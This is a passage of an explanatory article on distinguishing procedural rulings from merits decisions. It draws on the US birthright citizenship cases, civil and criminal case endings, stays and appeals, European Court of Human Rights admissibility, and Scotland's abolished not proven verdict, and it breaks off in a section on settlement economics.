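# How AI Systems Should Explain Procedural and Substantive Outcomes in Contested Disputes

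## What it means to decide a dispute on the merits

Courts, regulators and scientific journals often close disputes without deciding who was right. Lawyers use *merits* to mean the substance of a dispute, which is whether the claim is right in fact and in law. A *merits finding* is a decision-maker's conclusion on that substance, based on a stated record and standard of proof. A *procedural ruling* decides whether, where, when or by whom a claim may be heard. Either can give one side what it asked for, so people can easily mistake a procedural win for a verdict on the claim. People now ask AI models about such outcomes, and they usually want a short answer.

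### One executive order, two Supreme Court rulings

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14160, directing federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States to mothers who were there unlawfully, or lawfully but temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or lawful permanent resident. The Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof", and the administration argued that this phrase excluded these children. Individuals, organisations and States sued. Three district courts, which are federal trial courts, concluded that the order was likely unlawful. Each issued a universal preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped officials from applying the policy to anyone in the country, including people who had not sued.

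The administration then asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions so that they protected only the people who had sued, but did not ask it to find the order lawful. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025), decided on 27 June by six votes to three, the majority held that universal injunctions "likely exceed" the authority Congress has given federal courts. It suspended these injunctions to the extent that they went further than needed to give complete relief to each plaintiff entitled to sue. Nobody had asked the Court to rule on citizenship at that stage, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion states, "The issue before us is one of remedy". Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the order was unconstitutional. Barrett called that analysis premature and said the Court took no position on whether it was right.

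People on opposite sides of immigration policy agreed that the Court had not decided the merits. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) recorded that the Court had ruled "without addressing the merits of the case". Arthur (2025), in *SCOTUS Issues ‘Birthright Citizenship’ Opinion that Says Nothing About Birthright Citizenship*, read the ruling the same way for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration.

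The challengers turned to a class action, a suit that a few people bring for everyone in the same position. The majority in CASA had pointed to it as the proper modern form of group litigation. In New Hampshire, a district court provisionally certified a nationwide class of affected children and issued a preliminary injunction for them. It had found, according to the case archive Oyez, that they were likely to succeed on their claims. The government asked the Supreme Court to take the case before the appeals court had ruled. The justices heard argument on 1 April 2026 and decided *Trump v. Barbara* on 30 June. Chief Justice John Roberts held that children born in the country to parents unlawfully or temporarily present are "citizens at birth" under the Fourteenth Amendment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*).

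Reports of a vote should distinguish support for the result from support for the reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) lists five justices as supporting the constitutional holding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but only because it broke the nationality statute. Three justices dissented, so the order lost 6–3 while the constitutional holding carried 5–4. Verfassungsblog's *(De)Valuing Citizenship* (2026) gives the 5–4 count, but Congressional Digest's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) describes a "6-3 majority opinion", which applies the vote on the result to the reasoning. The difference matters because Congress could narrow birthright citizenship by ordinary legislation under Kavanaugh's reasoning, whereas overriding the majority's holding takes a constitutional amendment.

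*Trump v. Barbara* (2026) is also a less clear-cut example of a merits decision than it looks. The justices were reviewing a preliminary injunction, which the New Hampshire district court had issued after finding that the challengers were likely to succeed. The Supreme Court answered the legal question outright, but its formal judgment is one sentence stating that the district court's judgment "is affirmed". The Congressional Research Service writes that the Court affirmed a decision "holding invalid" the executive order, which overstates what the district court had decided. Both cases reached the Supreme Court from preliminary injunctions, but only Barbara produced a ruling on citizenship, so the question put to the court matters as much as the stage of the case in working out what it decided.

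Schmidt and Funk's *The Equity Docket* describes two sides of the Court's work that roughly match the pair. On its ordinary docket, the Court answers questions of law after briefing and argument. On the other side, it sets the status of a law or executive action while a lawsuit continues. CASA falls on the second side, although it had oral argument and a long opinion. Such rulings are not rare. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* (2025) counted 29 emergency orders in cases about the second Trump administration by 23 December 2025.

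### The terms, as the same litigation used them

A *disposition* is what the decision-maker did with the case, such as dismiss, affirm, reverse or send back. The Court granted applications for a partial stay in CASA and affirmed in Barbara. SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc* page lists "Holding" and "Judgment" on separate lines. This distinction is worth copying because a disposition alone ("granted", "affirmed") doesn't show the legal point behind it. *Procedural posture* is the stage a case had reached and the question before the court at that stage.

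*Standing* is the requirement that a claimant have a personal stake that a court can remedy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set out the test in *CASA, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a later round of the original case. A claimant must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant likely caused and that a court order would likely redress. This round concerned Executive Order 14418, which Trump signed on 6 August 2026, about five weeks after *Barbara*. The order denied recognition to several further categories of children, including those with a parent classed as an "alien enemy" or employed by a foreign government. Two mothers in the case, Monica and Andrea, feared that officials would wrongly tie their families to gangs that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. To have standing, they had to show a credible threat that officials would apply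 the order to their children, but not prove that this would happen. A finding of standing did not mean that they were right about the Constitution.

The Maryland case also shows what *prejudice* means. A dismissal with prejudice bars the claimant from bringing the same claim again, and one without prejudice does not. Judges use these terms for motions too. On 28 August 2026 the judge denied, without prejudice, the families' request to block the new order, because their complaint predated the order and did not mention it. The families filed a supplement and a new motion later that day, and the judge granted the motion on 2 September. A headline on 28 August saying that the families had lost would have badly misled readers about their case, even though it described the ruling accurately.

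A *settlement* is an agreement that ends a dispute without a ruling on who was right, often with no admission of fault. If the government had withdrawn the 2025 order in return for the families dropping their suits, the families would have kept their children's citizenship papers and there would have been no ruling in *Barbara*.

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may find a fact. American civil courts usually ask whether the fact is more likely than not, and criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a person can be acquitted of an assault and still lose a civil suit over it without either court having erred. The birthright cases were mostly about questions of law, where the standard of proof matters little. The more important test was the one for a *provisional order*, a temporary order made before the final decision. The Maryland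 judge had to find that the families were likely to succeed on the merits and likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order, that the balance of hardship favoured them, and that an injunction served the public interest. A finding that a party is likely to succeed is a forecast of the merits, which a judge may make with great confidence and still revise at the end of the case.

The phrase "on the merits" can also mislead when quoted out of context. In CASA, the majority wrote that the government was "likely to succeed on the merits of its argument regarding the scope of relief". Without the words after "merits", this sounds like a prediction that the citizenship order would survive. Barrett wrote that a party seeking a stay must show likely success on the issue before the court, which may be a threshold issue, and need not show that it will win the underlying suit.

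### Five questions, and three things to keep apart

Most confusion about an outcome clears up once someone asks who decided, what question they decided, on what record, under what standard, and with what effect. Three rulings in the birthright dispute differ on nearly all of these points.

| | CASA, June 2025 | Barbara, June 2026 | Maryland ruling, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Supreme Court, 6–3 | Supreme Court, 6–3 on the result and 5–4 on the Constitution | One district judge |
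| Which question | May a court block a policy for people who have not sued? | Are the children in the class citizens at birth? | Is the August 2026 order likely unconstitutional for the same class? |
| On what record | Emergency applications and oral argument | The New Hampshire record, briefs and oral argument | Expedited briefs, a hearing and the mothers' declarations |
| Under what standard | Likely success on that question, and irreparable harm | A direct answer on the law | Likely success, irreparable harm, balance of hardship, public interest |
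| With what effect | Narrower injunctions; citizenship undecided | Injunction upheld; a reading of the Constitution that binds every court | A temporary bar on applying the order to the class |

A ruling's effect is the part people most often guess at, and they can guess wrong. At least one nationwide block remained after CASA, because the majority had left the lower courts to work out what complete relief for the States required. Just Security, a law and policy site, described how Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts declined to narrow his universal injunction, finding that the States in his case needed all of it.

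The five questions help to separate three things that users often confuse: what the decision-maker did, what that settled, and what all the evidence suggests about the underlying claim. When CASA came out, the Court granted partial stays. This settled, for practical purposes, that district courts could not issue universal injunctions as such, but it did not settle the citizenship question. There was already evidence that the order was unlawful. Three district courts had found it likely unlawful, the Supreme Court's 1898 decision in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* supported the same conclusion, and the executive branch itself had long read the nationality statute as the challengers did. A careful observer could have said that the order was probably unlawful and that the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on it. Attorney General Pam Bondi expected the opposite outcome. According to The Daily Wire,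 she was "very confident" that the administration would eventually win on the merits, and so conceded that it had not yet done so. The administration lost a year later.

When a dispute is about law, a ruling from the highest court comes close to determining the correct answer, because the ruling is the law until someone changes it. One can still think it badly reasoned, as four justices did of the constitutional holding in Barbara. A court's finding on a factual question, such as whether a factory poisoned a well, can differ from what actually happened. The finding is strong evidence, but it is limited by what the parties presented to the court.

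Merits rulings also have limits, and the losing side will test them. In the Maryland case, the government argued that Barbara had established only that a parent's unlawful or temporary presence does not disqualify a child, which would leave room to exclude the child on some other ground. The judge called this a "distorted interpretation" because the Court had held that the children in the class are citizens. She found the August order "almost certainly unconstitutional" as applied to them, but declined to decide whether each of its new exceptions could ever be valid for anyone else. A Washington judge, Christopher Cooper, blocked the August order for another class on 25 November 2026. Curran (2026), in *Federal judge blocks Trump’s birthright citizenship order*, quotes him on citizenship as "the right to have rights", and the ACLU's *Federal Court Blocks New President Trump Birthright Citizenship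 Executive Order* (2026) quotes him saying that the President "cannot carve out new exceptions". Although this language sounds final, he granted a preliminary injunction.

### Why courts have procedural rules

Procedural rules serve real purposes, some of which are visible in these cases, and dismissing a procedural ruling as a technicality overlooks them. In August 2026, the Maryland judge plainly thought the families had a strong claim but still turned them away for five days, because a court cannot block conduct that the complaint does not allege. The defendant is entitled to know what it is answering. Standing limits courts to disputes in which someone has a personal stake and keeps them from giving general advice on public policy. Class actions have their own entry requirements, and in return the judgment binds the whole class, win or lose. The government complained in CASA that universal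 injunctions lacked this symmetry, because challengers could file in court after court and needed to win only once, while the government had to win everywhere, often on a rushed schedule with little information.

All this rests on the idea that a court's power has limits even when a party has broken the law. Barrett's example was *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), where the Supreme Court concluded that James Madison, then Secretary of State, had acted unlawfully, but that it had no jurisdiction to order him to comply. Madison "won" in the sense that the Court issued no order against him, but it would be dishonest to say that the Court had cleared him.

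The dissenters in CASA thought the majority had its priorities wrong. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dismissed the question of historical remedies as "mind-numbingly technical", and Sotomayor warned that "No right is safe" if people must organise a class action before a court can protect them all. Their objection is serious, and it depends on the ruling having had major practical consequences. If no class had formed and no State had kept its broad injunction, officials could have begun applying the 2025 order to other families' children 30 days after the decision, while the order's legality was still undecided. Calling CASA "merely procedural" would have understated its effect on those families.

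### The one-sentence question

People who ask an AI model about these outcomes tend to ask "did they win?" or "were they cleared?" and expect a one-sentence answer. A true answer to either question can mislead. *Supreme Court, in birthright citizenship case, limits judges' power to block Trump's policies nationwide* (Dwyer and Hutzler, 2025) described CASA as "handing Trump a win", which was accurate on the question of injunctions. A model that answered "yes, Trump won the birthright citizenship case" in July 2025 would have had the disposition right but left the user believing something false about who is a citizen. "Cleared" is worse, because it implies that someone examined the accusation and rejected it, when a court may have found only that the accuser sued too late or in the wrong place.

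A model whose training text ends in early 2026 has read about CASA but not Barbara. Unless it looks up the *subsequent history*, meaning what later happened to a decision, it will describe a question as open even though the Supreme Court has since answered it. An accurate explanation can be shorter than it might seem. In July 2025, it was correct to say in one sentence that "Trump won limits on nationwide injunctions, but the Court did not decide whether his order was lawful."

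## What each kind of court outcome settles and leaves open

The first step in working out who won a case is to look at how it ended, because judges consider different things at different stages. For example, residents might sue a factory owner in a US federal court, alleging that waste from the factory poisoned their well. The court's clerk files their complaint without checking whether the accusations in it are true, so at this point anyone reporting on the case can say only what the residents allege. Apart from settlement, the suit can then end in at least seven ways, most of them without a ruling on what was in the water.

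### From complaint to verdict

A federal judge must have jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a case, before deciding anything about the well. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) that "Hypothetical jurisdiction produces nothing more than a hypothetical judgment". In *235. Hypothetical Jurisdiction in Mullin v. Doe*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck interprets this to mean that a court without jurisdiction has no authority to declare what the law is. The residents might fail this requirement because they drink from a different well and have suffered no harm, which would leave them without standing. If they wanted only an order to stop the dumping and the factory closed for good after they sued, their case would be moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer make any difference to them. In either situation, the judge would dismiss the suit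 without deciding whether the well was poisoned.

A single ruling can reject one claim because courts may not hear it and decide another on its substance. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court reviewed orders that had stopped the government from ending Temporary Protected Status for Haitians and Syrians. The status lets people from countries in crisis stay in the United States. The majority held that Congress had barred courts from hearing claims that officials broke the statute's rules when they ended the protection, so it did not decide whether they had. As Vladeck summarises it, courts cannot postpone a termination even when such a claim is valid. The Haitian challengers also claimed that the decision was racially motivated. The majority considered the substance of that claim and found that they had not proved it. Reporting only that the Court upheld the terminations omits this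 difference.

The residents might also have sued too late. Statutes of limitations set deadlines for suing, partly because memories fade and documents disappear. A dismissal on this ground settles that the deadline passed but leaves open whether the residents' claims about the water are true.

If the suit is in time, the owner can still ask the judge to dismiss it for failure to state a claim. The judge assumes that all the factual allegations are true, "even if doubtful in fact" (*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, 2007, quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*), and asks whether the law would then give the residents a remedy. A complaint can fail because the law offers no remedy for this kind of harm, or because it contains too little detail, since labels and bare conclusions don't count as factual allegations. If the problem is too little detail, judges often let the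 claimant try again. Claimants often announce a refusal to dismiss as a victory, but it proves as little about the well as a dismissal does, because both rulings apply the law to assumed facts.

Under Rule 41(a), the residents can drop the suit without the judge's permission until the owner files an answer or asks for summary judgment, and they may normally sue again. But a second withdrawal of the same claim by notice counts as "an adjudication on the merits". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that part of the rule in a dispute over three nearly identical suits that a company called Cabot had filed in different courts in April 2012. Cabot's lawyer then discussed keeping only one of them without getting every party to sign an agreement. A claimant who withdraws duplicate suits can therefore have a withdrawal treated as a defeat. The wording of Rule 41(a) may soon change.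 A rules committee approved amendments in June 2026 for submission to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, according to the U.S. Courts' *Hon. Jesse Furman and Hon. Philip Halpern (21-CV-O)*.

Default is the reverse situation, in which the owner never responds. The court then treats the factual allegations as admitted, except those about the amount of damages, and enters judgment for the residents. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* limit such a judgment to the kind and amount of relief the complaint demanded. The residents can enforce it like any other judgment. But "a court found that the factory poisoned the well" would be a poor description of the ruling, because nobody tested the evidence.

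Summary judgment comes after the parties have exchanged documents and taken sworn testimony. The judge asks whether the evidence leaves any dispute about an important fact for a jury to resolve. If the residents' only expert cannot connect the chemical in the well to the factory, no reasonable jury could find for them, and the owner wins without a trial. This is a decision on the merits, although the judge does not choose between believable witnesses and is not required to make findings of fact. A refusal of summary judgment means only that at least one issue remains for trial.

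At trial, the residents must show that the factory more likely than not poisoned the well. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members and must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. How much a reader can learn from the verdict depends on its form. A general verdict for the owner could mean that the jurors thought the water was clean, or that they blamed a neighbouring farm. In a special verdict, the jurors answer written questions on each factual issue. When a judge tries the case alone, the rules require specific findings of fact and separate conclusions of law, so a reader can see what the court believed and why. A judge can also override a jury's verdict if the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to reach it.

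| How things stand | Who decides | Which question | On what record | Under what standard | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint filed | Nobody yet | None | The claimant's allegations | None | The case begins |
| Dismissal: no jurisdiction, no standing, or moot | Judge | May this court hear the case? | The complaint and any evidence about jurisdiction | The claimant must show that the court has power; a party alleging mootness must show it | Claim undecided; a new suit is possible if the defect is curable |
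| Dismissal: too late | Judge | Did the claimant sue in time? | The relevant dates | The statute of limitations | Usually no second suit in the same court |
| Dismissal: failure to state a claim | Judge | Would these facts entitle the claimant to a remedy? | The complaint | The judge assumes that the facts are true | Decides law only; usually final unless the judge allows a new complaint |
| Voluntary dismissal | Claimant | None | None | None | Usually free to sue again the first time |
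| Default judgment | Clerk or judge | Did the defendant respond? | The complaint, and proof of damages where needed | Allegations count as admitted | Enforceable, though the court may reopen it |
| Summary judgment | Judge | Is there a factual dispute to try? | Documents and sworn testimony | Could a reasonable jury find for the other side? | Decides the merits, subject to appeal |
| Verdict | Jury, or judge alone | Is the defendant liable? | Trial evidence | Usually more likely than not | A merits finding, subject to appeal |

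A court can usually revise a ruling on only some of the claims in a case until it has resolved every claim against every party. A mid-case report that the owner "won" may refer to a ruling on only one of six claims.

### When "on the merits" does not mean the merits

The wording of a judge's order is not a reliable way to sort these endings into "merits" and "procedure." Under Rule 41(b) (*Rule 41. Dismissal of Actions*), an involuntary dismissal "operates as an adjudication on the merits" unless the order states otherwise or the dismissal is for lack of jurisdiction, improper venue (the wrong place to sue), or failure to join a party whom the case needs. If the residents' lawyer ignores a court order and the judge dismisses the case for that reason before anyone has examined a water sample, the dismissal is still labeled an adjudication on the merits by default.

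The Supreme Court dealt with the confusion in *Semtek International Inc. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2001). Semtek had sued Lockheed in a California state court, and Lockheed had moved the case to a federal court there. The federal judge dismissed it "on the merits" because California's time limit had expired. Semtek then brought the same claims in Maryland, where the time limit had not expired. The Maryland courts dismissed that suit too, reasoning that the federal dismissal was a decision on the merits and so barred the claims everywhere.

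The justices unanimously disagreed. Scalia wrote that a judgment "on the merits" originally meant one that passed directly on the substance of a claim, but that the term had changed and no longer always meant a judgment that blocks the claim in every court. In Rule 41(b), it means the opposite of "without prejudice," so the claimant cannot refile in the same court. He thought it would be odd for a default provision on a court's own procedure to contain a rule about what other courts must do. The broader reading would also have given defendants a reason to seek federal court, where a missed California deadline could have ended a claim nationwide even if a California state court's dismissal would not have. A dismissal's effect in other courts depends on the law of the state where the federal court sits, here California. The Supreme Court sent the case back on that basis, without deciding whether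 Semtek's accusations were true or whether the Maryland suit would survive.

H2O's casebook page on *Semtek International Inc. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* warns students not to reason from whether a time limit is "substantive" or "procedural". Two other questions are more useful: whether anyone examined the substance, and whether the claimant can sue again. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. If a judge dismisses the well suit as late, the judge has examined nothing about the water, but the residents cannot return to that court. If the judge finds their complaint too vague, the judge has considered the law but may still let them file a better one. The factory owner could accurately quote an order as dismissing the case "on the merits" and leave a reader believing that a court had tested the water.

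### Provisional orders and what they predict

A claimant who wants a preliminary injunction must be likely to succeed, as the families in the Maryland citizenship case were. Courts have no agreed way of working out "likely" when a claimant has to win several separate points. Vladeck, building on an argument by the law professor Will Baude, gives the example of a claimant with a 71% chance each of establishing jurisdiction and of being right on the law. If the two are independent, the chance of winning on both is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%. A third such point would reduce it to about 36%, so the claimant would probably lose the case despite being likely to win each point.

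In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, called this "a multiplicative problem". A later Fourth Circuit opinion cautioned that such language could be read as departing from the established test. Vladeck notes that another scholar, Kevin Clermont, rejects the multiplication. The points in a real case are rarely independent, which makes simple multiplication less reliable. Even so, two judges could agree on the strength of every argument but disagree about whether the claimant is "likely to succeed".

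A related dispute is whether a court must settle its jurisdiction before predicting the outcome on the merits. In one part of *Mullin v. Doe*, Justice Samuel Alito argued that it need not, because a court considering interim relief makes "only a predictive—not a final—decision". Only three other justices joined that part, so it is not a holding of the Court. Vladeck objects that such a prediction is still a pronouncement on the law, possibly by a court with no power to make one.

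A stay pauses a lower court's order while an appeal continues, and the person seeking one may not have to show that they will probably win. In *Merrill v. Milligan* (2022), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the ordinary test requires a reasonable probability that the Supreme Court will take the case, a "fair prospect" that it will reverse, and likely irreparable harm without a stay. The Court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. A three-judge district court had found that Alabama's congressional map likely diluted Black residents' votes in violation of the Voting Rights Act, and had ordered a new map. The Supreme Court stayed that order by five votes to four, about seven weeks before absentee voting in the primaries was due to begin. Kavanaugh wrote that the stay was "not a ruling on the merits" and relied mainly on the principle that federal courts should not change election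 rules shortly before an election. He thought that both Alabama and the plaintiffs had a fair prospect of success.

Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the ordinary test for a stay includes the merits, and that the lower court had followed existing law. The Supreme Court confirmed her reading of that law in 2023, when it upheld the finding against Alabama with Kavanaugh in the majority. By then, the State had held its 2022 congressional election under the map.

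In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court explained how much weight such orders should carry. President Trump had removed Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission without giving a cause, although the statute allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court stayed a district court order protecting them because it had granted a similar stay two months earlier in *Trump v. Wilcox*, a case about two other agencies. It said its interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". If another commissioner is removed on similar facts, a judge should therefore normally let the removal take effect during the lawsuit, but can still conclude that it was unlawful.

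Kagan complained in dissent that *Wilcox* had contained only a sentence hinting at the merits, and that the majority was "layering nothing on nothing". Vladeck, in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, points out that the Court had given precedential effect to unsigned orders before without trying to explain why, and he finds its explanation here unpersuasive. Their concern is that if a thinly reasoned order controls later cases, lower courts have to follow its conclusion without knowing the reasons for it.

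In this case the final ruling went the same way as the stay. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Court held 6–3 that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court also ruled that day that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before Trump fired her. A ruling on that ground does not establish whether the accusation against her was true.

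Alabama obtained a stay and later lost, while the party that obtained the stay in *Boyle* later won, so a stay alone is weak evidence of who will win. The justices' reasons, when they give any, are better evidence. When they stayed a further injunction against an Alabama map in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), they explained why the State was likely to succeed on both claims against it. That was a forecast of the merits, unlike the unexplained stay of 2022.

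As in CASA, a court can find that the government is likely to succeed on a question other than whether its policy is lawful. On 24 August 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court stayed a judgment that protected several States from parts of an executive order on mail voting. It found that the government was likely to prevail because the States had sued too early. The Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026) explains that federal agencies had not yet issued the final regulations needed to carry out the order. The group calls the order unlawful but acknowledges that the justices did not decide whether it is.

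The effects of a provisional order can outlast it. Ahilan Arulanantham, a law professor who represents Venezuelans with Temporary Protected Status, told SCOTUSblog that the government had deported at least hundreds of them, and probably thousands, since the Supreme Court's interim orders. They are unlikely to be able to return even if the courts eventually find that ending their protection was unlawful. Anyone describing such an order, or an international one such as the International Court of Justice's order on Gaza, has to explain that the legal question is still open but the consequences may be permanent.

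### Appeals, and refusals to hear them

When an appeals court *affirms*, it leaves the lower court's judgment in place, even if its judges might have reached a different conclusion themselves. They overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, so a finding survives if it is plausible on the whole record. When the court *reverses*, it holds that the lower court got the appealed question wrong, and that question may be narrow. If the residents win an appeal about standing, they can continue their suit. When the court *vacates* a judgment, it cancels it, sometimes without finding any mistake in it. Courts sometimes do this when a dispute becomes moot during the appeal, so that the loser isn't bound by a ruling that no court can now review. When the court *remands* a case, it sends it back to the lower court for more work.

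The litigation over Alabama's electoral map produced several of these outcomes. After losing in the Supreme Court in 2023, the State adopted another map without a second district in which Black voters had an opportunity to elect their preferred candidate. The district court held an 11-day trial with 51 witnesses and permanently blocked that map in 2025. While Alabama's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court changed the test for vote-dilution claims in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). It then vacated the injunctions and remanded the cases for reconsideration under the new test. Two weeks later the district court blocked the map again on largely the same grounds, and the justices stayed that order on 2 June. The headline "Supreme Court throws out ruling against Alabama" would have been accurate in May, but the Court had not ruled that the map was lawful.

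The Supreme Court can decline to hear most cases. A party asks for a writ of certiorari, and four of the nine justices must vote to grant it. The Court wrote in *United States v. Carver* (1923) that a denial expresses no opinion on the merits, as it had told lawyers many times. Justices may turn a case down because lower courts have not yet disagreed about the issue, because the factual record makes the issue hard to reach, or because the issue matters to few people besides the parties. News reports often wrongly describe a denial as a ruling on the merits.

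A refusal to hear a case leaves the lower court's judgment in force between the parties and usually ends their case, but it creates no national precedent. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court provided that its stay would end automatically if it later declined to hear the dispute. If the commissioners had won in the appeals court, a refusal could have put them back in office without any justice endorsing their argument. The Court is obliged to take a few appeals, including many redistricting cases. Unlike a refusal, a one-line affirmance without argument in one of these appeals is a decision on the merits, although lower courts can rely only on the result and not on any particular reasoning.

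Sometimes the Court agrees to hear a case and then dismisses it "as improvidently granted", which has much the same legal meaning as refusing it at the start. *Moyle v. United States* (2024) concerned whether a federal law on emergency hospital care overrides part of Idaho's abortion ban. A district court had blocked that part of the ban, but the justices stayed the injunction while they considered the case. After hearing argument, they dismissed the case and lifted the stay, which restored the injunction. Patients in Idaho regained some access to emergency abortions, but the Court had not decided the legal question. The federal government dropped the suit in March 2025 after a change of administration.

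### Criminal cases and innocence

American criminal trials test whether the prosecution can prove guilt. Courts seldom find that someone is innocent, and none of the usual ways a case ends amounts to such a finding.

Prosecutors decline or drop charges for many reasons, including weak evidence, a witness who will not testify, a shortage of staff, and a belief that they have the wrong person. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied unless the prosecutors say. Prosecutors can often still bring the charges until the time limit expires. A dismissal with prejudice prevents that, but it is not a finding of innocence. When the Justice Department asked in 2025 to drop its corruption case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, Judge Dale Ho dismissed it with prejudice so that the government could not pressure Adams by threatening to bring the charges again. Ho expressly took no position on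 whether the case had merit.

An acquittal is more final than a dropped charge. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy stops the same government from trying the person again for the same offence, even if the judge made a serious legal error. But a jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, even when it thinks the defendant is probably guilty, so a "not guilty" verdict doesn't show whether the jury thought the defendant was innocent. In *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the government to try to confiscate a man's guns after a jury had acquitted him of dealing in firearms without a licence, because the confiscation case was civil and had a lower standard of proof. If a jury cannot agree on a verdict, the defendant has not been acquitted, and prosecutors may usually try the case again.

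A guilty plea is an admission and produces a conviction without a trial. Federal judges must find that the plea has a factual basis, but they do so without testing witnesses as a trial would. Some innocent people plead guilty because the sentence offered is much shorter than the one they would risk at trial. In *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed a defendant to plead guilty while insisting he was innocent. Someone who pleads no contest accepts conviction and punishment without admitting the facts, and federal evidence rules generally keep that plea out of a later civil suit. It would be accurate to write that the person "was convicted after pleading no contest", but not that they "admitted" the offence.

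When a court vacates a conviction, the defendant regains the presumption of innocence, as the Supreme Court held in *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017). The reason for vacating it determines what the decision suggests about the facts. A faulty jury instruction usually leads to a new trial and reveals little about who committed the crime. If an appeals court finds that the evidence was too weak to convict, the prosecution cannot retry the defendant. DNA that matches another suspect comes much closer to showing innocence. To receive compensation for wrongful imprisonment under federal law, claimants must have had their conviction set aside on suitable grounds and must also prove that they did not commit the acts charged.

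A pardon removes some or all of the legal consequences of an offence. Presidents can pardon someone who has never been charged, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. In *Lorance v. Commandant* (2021), a pardoned army officer still wanted to challenge his conviction, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to treat his acceptance of the pardon as a legal confession of guilt. People often repeat a line from *Burdick v. United States* (1915) suggesting that accepting a pardon is such a confession. A pardon supports a claim of innocence only when the official grants it for that reason and says so.

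### Two contrasts from Europe

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. When it declares an application inadmissible, the reason is often procedural. For example, the applicant may not have tried the national courts first, or may have missed the deadline of four months after the final national decision. But the Court can also declare an application inadmissible because of its substance. Under "Inadmissibility based on the merits", the Court's *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026) lists "manifestly ill-founded" as by far the most common ground, which means that a preliminary look at the application's substance shows no appearance of a violation. The word "manifestly" is misleading, because the judges sometimes ask both sides for their arguments and write long, detailed reasons before reaching that conclusion.

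The guide's introduction uses "merits" more narrowly, to refer to the full examination that normally leads to a judgment. It describes the overwhelming majority of applications as rejected without an examination on the merits. Of the 39,190 applications the Court disposed of in 2020, it declared inadmissible or struck out 37,289, or 95%. "Strasbourg rejected the complaint" could therefore mean that the applicant missed a deadline or that judges studied the argument and found it baseless. Some applicants in effect ask the Court to redo a national court's fact-finding, which is not its job. Rejecting an application for that reason does not confirm that the national court got the facts right.

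Scottish juries could once choose between guilty, not guilty and *not proven*, an unusual form of acquittal that no statute defined. Scottish Business News' *Scotland's not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform* describes not proven as legally equivalent to not guilty. The name, however, suggested that the court still suspected the accused. Justice Secretary Angela Constance called the verdict "widely misunderstood" and argued that it denied complainers closure while leaving a stigma on the accused.

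Members of the Scottish Parliament voted by 71 to 46 for the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), which abolished the not proven verdict. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026. On the same date, the majority needed to convict rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. The Law Society of Scotland objected to the verdict's removal. Its *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the old rules still apply if, before that date, the indictment was read to the jurors or, in a trial without a jury, the first witness was sworn in. A person who received a not proven verdict in an earlier trial remains acquitted, just as if they had been found not guilty.

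## What a settlement or dismissal says about the underlying claim

The suit over the poisoned well could also end with the factory owner paying the residents and the residents dropping their claim. Many people would take the payment as a hint that the waste reached the well, while the owner's lawyers would call it a business decision. Either could be right. An outcome is evidence for a claim only to the extent that valid claims end that way more often than invalid ones. For settlements the difference can be small, because defendants who expect to win at trial also have reasons to pay.

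### Why a defendant who expects to win might pay

Let p be the residents' probability of winning at trial and D the damages they would then receive. Let c_p and c_d be the residents' and the owner's trial costs, with each side paying its own lawyers, as is usual in American courts. On average, a trial would bring the residents pD − c_p and cost the owner pD + c_d, so a settlement anywhere between those two figures leaves both sides better off than a trial would. The range is c_p + c_d wide because that is the total the two sides save by avoiding trial.

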